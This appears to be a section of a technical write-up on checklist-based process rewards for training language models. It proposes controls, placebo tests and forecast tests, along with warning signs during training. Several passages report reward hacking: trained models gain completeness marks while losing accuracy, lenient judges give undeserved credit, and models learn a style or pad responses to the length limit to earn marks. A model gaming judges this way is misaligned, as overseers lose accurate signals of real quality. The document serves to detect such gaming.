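The table shows what five versions would add to the weighted outcome reward for responses A to D from the earlier example. The responses have outcome rewards of 0.8, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5 and process rewards of 0.50, 0.25, 0.50 and 0, and $\alpha$ is 0.5.

| Version | Amount added | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist reward | $0.05\,[c - \alpha o]_+$ | 0.0050 | 0 | 0.0125 | 0 |
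| Unsubtracted | $0.05\,c$ | 0.0250 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 | 0 |
| Matched weights | $0.0514\,c$ | 0.0257 | 0.0129 | 0.0257 | 0 |
| Clip alone | $0.05\,[c - 0.325]_+$ | 0.0088 | 0 | 0.0088 | 0 |
| Shuffled baseline | $0.05\,[c - \alpha o']_+$ | 0.0125 | 0 | 0.0050 | 0 |

The matched-weights version reproduces the reweighting without a baseline or a clip. The developer would recalculate the weight as $\alpha$ changes, using values recorded during a run with the checklist reward. If this version performs as well as the checklist reward, neither the clip nor the subtraction is needed.

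**Clip alone** replaces the baseline with a fixed cut-off, here the average of the four baselines. The cut-off does not depend on the quality of the answer, so A and C receive the same bonus for equally good reasoning. If this version matches the checklist reward, the benefit comes from ignoring weaker traces, and predicting the process reward from the outcome reward is unnecessary.

**Shuffled baseline.** $o'$ is another response's outcome reward. In the table, A and B swap baselines with C and D, so A now receives the larger bonus. Shuffling within a prompt keeps the same set of cut-offs but breaks the link between each response's answer and its baseline. This has no effect when the answers tie, so a second version should shuffle baselines across the whole batch.

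A further control would shuffle the process rewards among the responses to each prompt. The rewards would stay similar in size but no longer depend on the quality of the reasoning. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) used a similar control when training agents with an additional prediction task. The agents scored 69.3 percent when the text to predict was correct and 76.0 percent when it was shuffled, so the correct content could not explain the gain from the added task.

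Even random rewards sometimes help. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama models improved little or got worse. Researchers still dispute the reason, and Gupta and Joshi recommend that every study include a random-reward control and more than one model family.

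*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) is a good template for this kind of test. It trained each version with the same three seeds and included a control that lacked only the feature under study. On the smaller model, the full method beat ordinary training by 2.1 to 2.4 points and the control by 1.2 to 1.5, so the control achieved nearly two fifths of the improvement.

### Who should judge the answers

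GPT-4o wrote the checklists and GPT-4.1 judged the answers, so the two may share preferences. GPT-4.1 was also instructed to consider depth and level of detail, and many checklist items are about completeness, so a model could win by covering more points even if some were wrong or unnecessary.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found this problem when they trained a model to satisfy checklists for its answers to medical questions. Judges who used the checklists preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts. Without the checklists, the same judges preferred the original model on 78.4 percent. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

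GPT-4.1 did not see the checklists, so the gains Liu and colleagues found did not come from marking against them. But people should still compare at least a sample of the answers without knowing which version wrote them. A developer can also use tasks with checkable results, such as factual questions or instructions with a strict word limit. These would show whether the extra reasoning improves accuracy or only makes answers seem more thorough.

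### A placebo test for the surplus

Rothstein tested value-added models by looking for "effects" of teachers on pupils' scores from before those teachers taught them. A test of the surplus likewise needs a result that good reasoning about the prompt could not have caused.

One option is to score each trace against the checklist for an unrelated prompt. For example, a trace about problems in education should not earn marks for tracking the letters in a word puzzle. If the traces that score well on their own checklist also score better than others on the unrelated one, the judge is probably rewarding general style.

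Suppose a trace's process reward is $g + s$, where $g$ reflects how well it deals with the prompt and $s$ is a bonus for style. If the wrong checklist gives the trace the same style bonus and $g$ doesn't affect that score, the covariance between the two scores is the variance of $s$. For example, if process rewards for the same prompt have a variance of 0.040 and a covariance of 0.012 with the wrong-checklist scores, style accounts for 30 percent of the variance in process reward.

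As with Rothstein's test, failing this test does not prove bias, because some checklist items, such as one about "logical connections", could apply to good reasoning on almost any subject. The developer should therefore choose wrong checklists whose items are specific. Converting the marks to process rewards turns low marks into zeros, so the test should use the judge's original marks.

A second placebo can detect sorting bias across prompts. The preferred answers in the BPO dataset predate this training, so the model's reasoning cannot have affected them. If prompts whose preferred answers get low reward-model scores also tend to have high surpluses, the baseline probably reflects differences between prompts.

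### A forecast test

Value-added researchers also checked whether teachers' ratings predicted the scores of pupils randomly assigned to those teachers. Resampling answers from a trace, suggested earlier as an occasional audit, allows a similar test of the surplus.

The developer would choose pairs of traces from the same prompt that have similar outcome rewards but different surpluses. The model would then write eight new answers from each trace, and the developer would check whether the higher-surplus traces lead to better answers on average.

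The test must compare the new answers only with each other. An unlucky original answer lowers the baseline and raises the surplus, so new answers from the same trace will tend to be better even if the reasoning is ordinary. Comparing them with the original would count this regression to the mean as a success. A different reward model, or people, should score the new answers so that biases in the training score don't affect the result.

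This test takes much less compute than repeated training. For 200 pairs, it requires 3,200 new answers. Suppose outcome rewards for answers from one trace have a standard deviation of 0.05, and the true difference between paired traces has a standard deviation of 0.03. The average difference then has a standard error of about 0.003, and the test would detect an advantage of 0.008, or about 0.7 points of raw answer score, 80 percent of the time.

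The developer can test the clip the same way, by checking whether higher process rewards still predict better new answers among traces below their baselines. If they do, the clip is discarding useful information. Otherwise, it is mostly removing noise, which would help explain why the checklist reward beat the unsubtracted version.

*Aligning Thoughts with Answers* suggests a way to avoid sampling new answers. Its method replaces the model's answer with a reference answer and measures how probable that answer is after the trace. The probability of the model's own answer would be a poor substitute, because it mainly shows whether the answer is consistent with the trace. For the BPO prompts, a developer could measure how much each trace favors the preferred answer over the rejected one. The method is less suitable for essays, where many good answers share little wording with the reference.

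A forecast test can fail because the model's answers barely depend on its written reasoning. To check this, the developer could swap reasoning traces between responses and see whether the answers change. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) also tests whether a separate model can predict the answer from the question and the reasoning.

A developer may value clear reasoning even if it does not improve the answer. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) provides a suitable check. A separate judge rates responses with correct answers for qualities such as consistency and relevance, and the researchers test whether the paper's additional scores distinguish the responses with better reasoning.

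### Warning signs during training

The checklist judge needs close monitoring. Mahmoud and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the same model line, as a judge of answers. Measured against the verdicts of a panel of stronger models, it wrongly credited 37.1 percent of medical criteria and 31.0 percent of science criteria. The version may differ from the one Liu and colleagues used, and marking reasoning traces on five levels is a different task from judging answers. Still, a judge this lenient would give a model many chances to earn marks it doesn't deserve.

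The following signs would justify pausing a run and reading a sample of traces.

- **A stronger judge's score falls while the training judge's score rises.** Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, used both kinds of judge every 20 steps while training Qwen3-8B on medical checklists. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72 percent. A fixed bias in either judge could not have produced these opposite trends.
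- **Stronger judges reject a growing share of newly earned marks.** In medical training with a weak judge, Mahmoud and colleagues saw this share rise from 39 to 65 percent. With a stronger judge it stayed between 15 and 21 percent.
- **Traces lose marks when another model rephrases them.** Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 43 percent of the gain in process reward disappeared after rephrasing, which suggests that the model had learned a style.
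- **Many groups receive identical marks.** *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that all eight responses earned full checklist credit in 41.2 percent of groups late in one run, so the checklist could no longer distinguish them. For the surplus, groups in which every trace earns zero are an equally important sign.
- **Responses approach the length limit,** which is 4,096 tokens in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on surface features of legal reasoning filled its token budget before it wrote an answer.
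- **The bonus decides more groups.** The developer can recalculate each group's advantages without the bonus and count how often the highest-ranked response changes. If that share rises, the process reward has more influence than its weight of 0.05 suggests, and errors in the judge's marks matter more.
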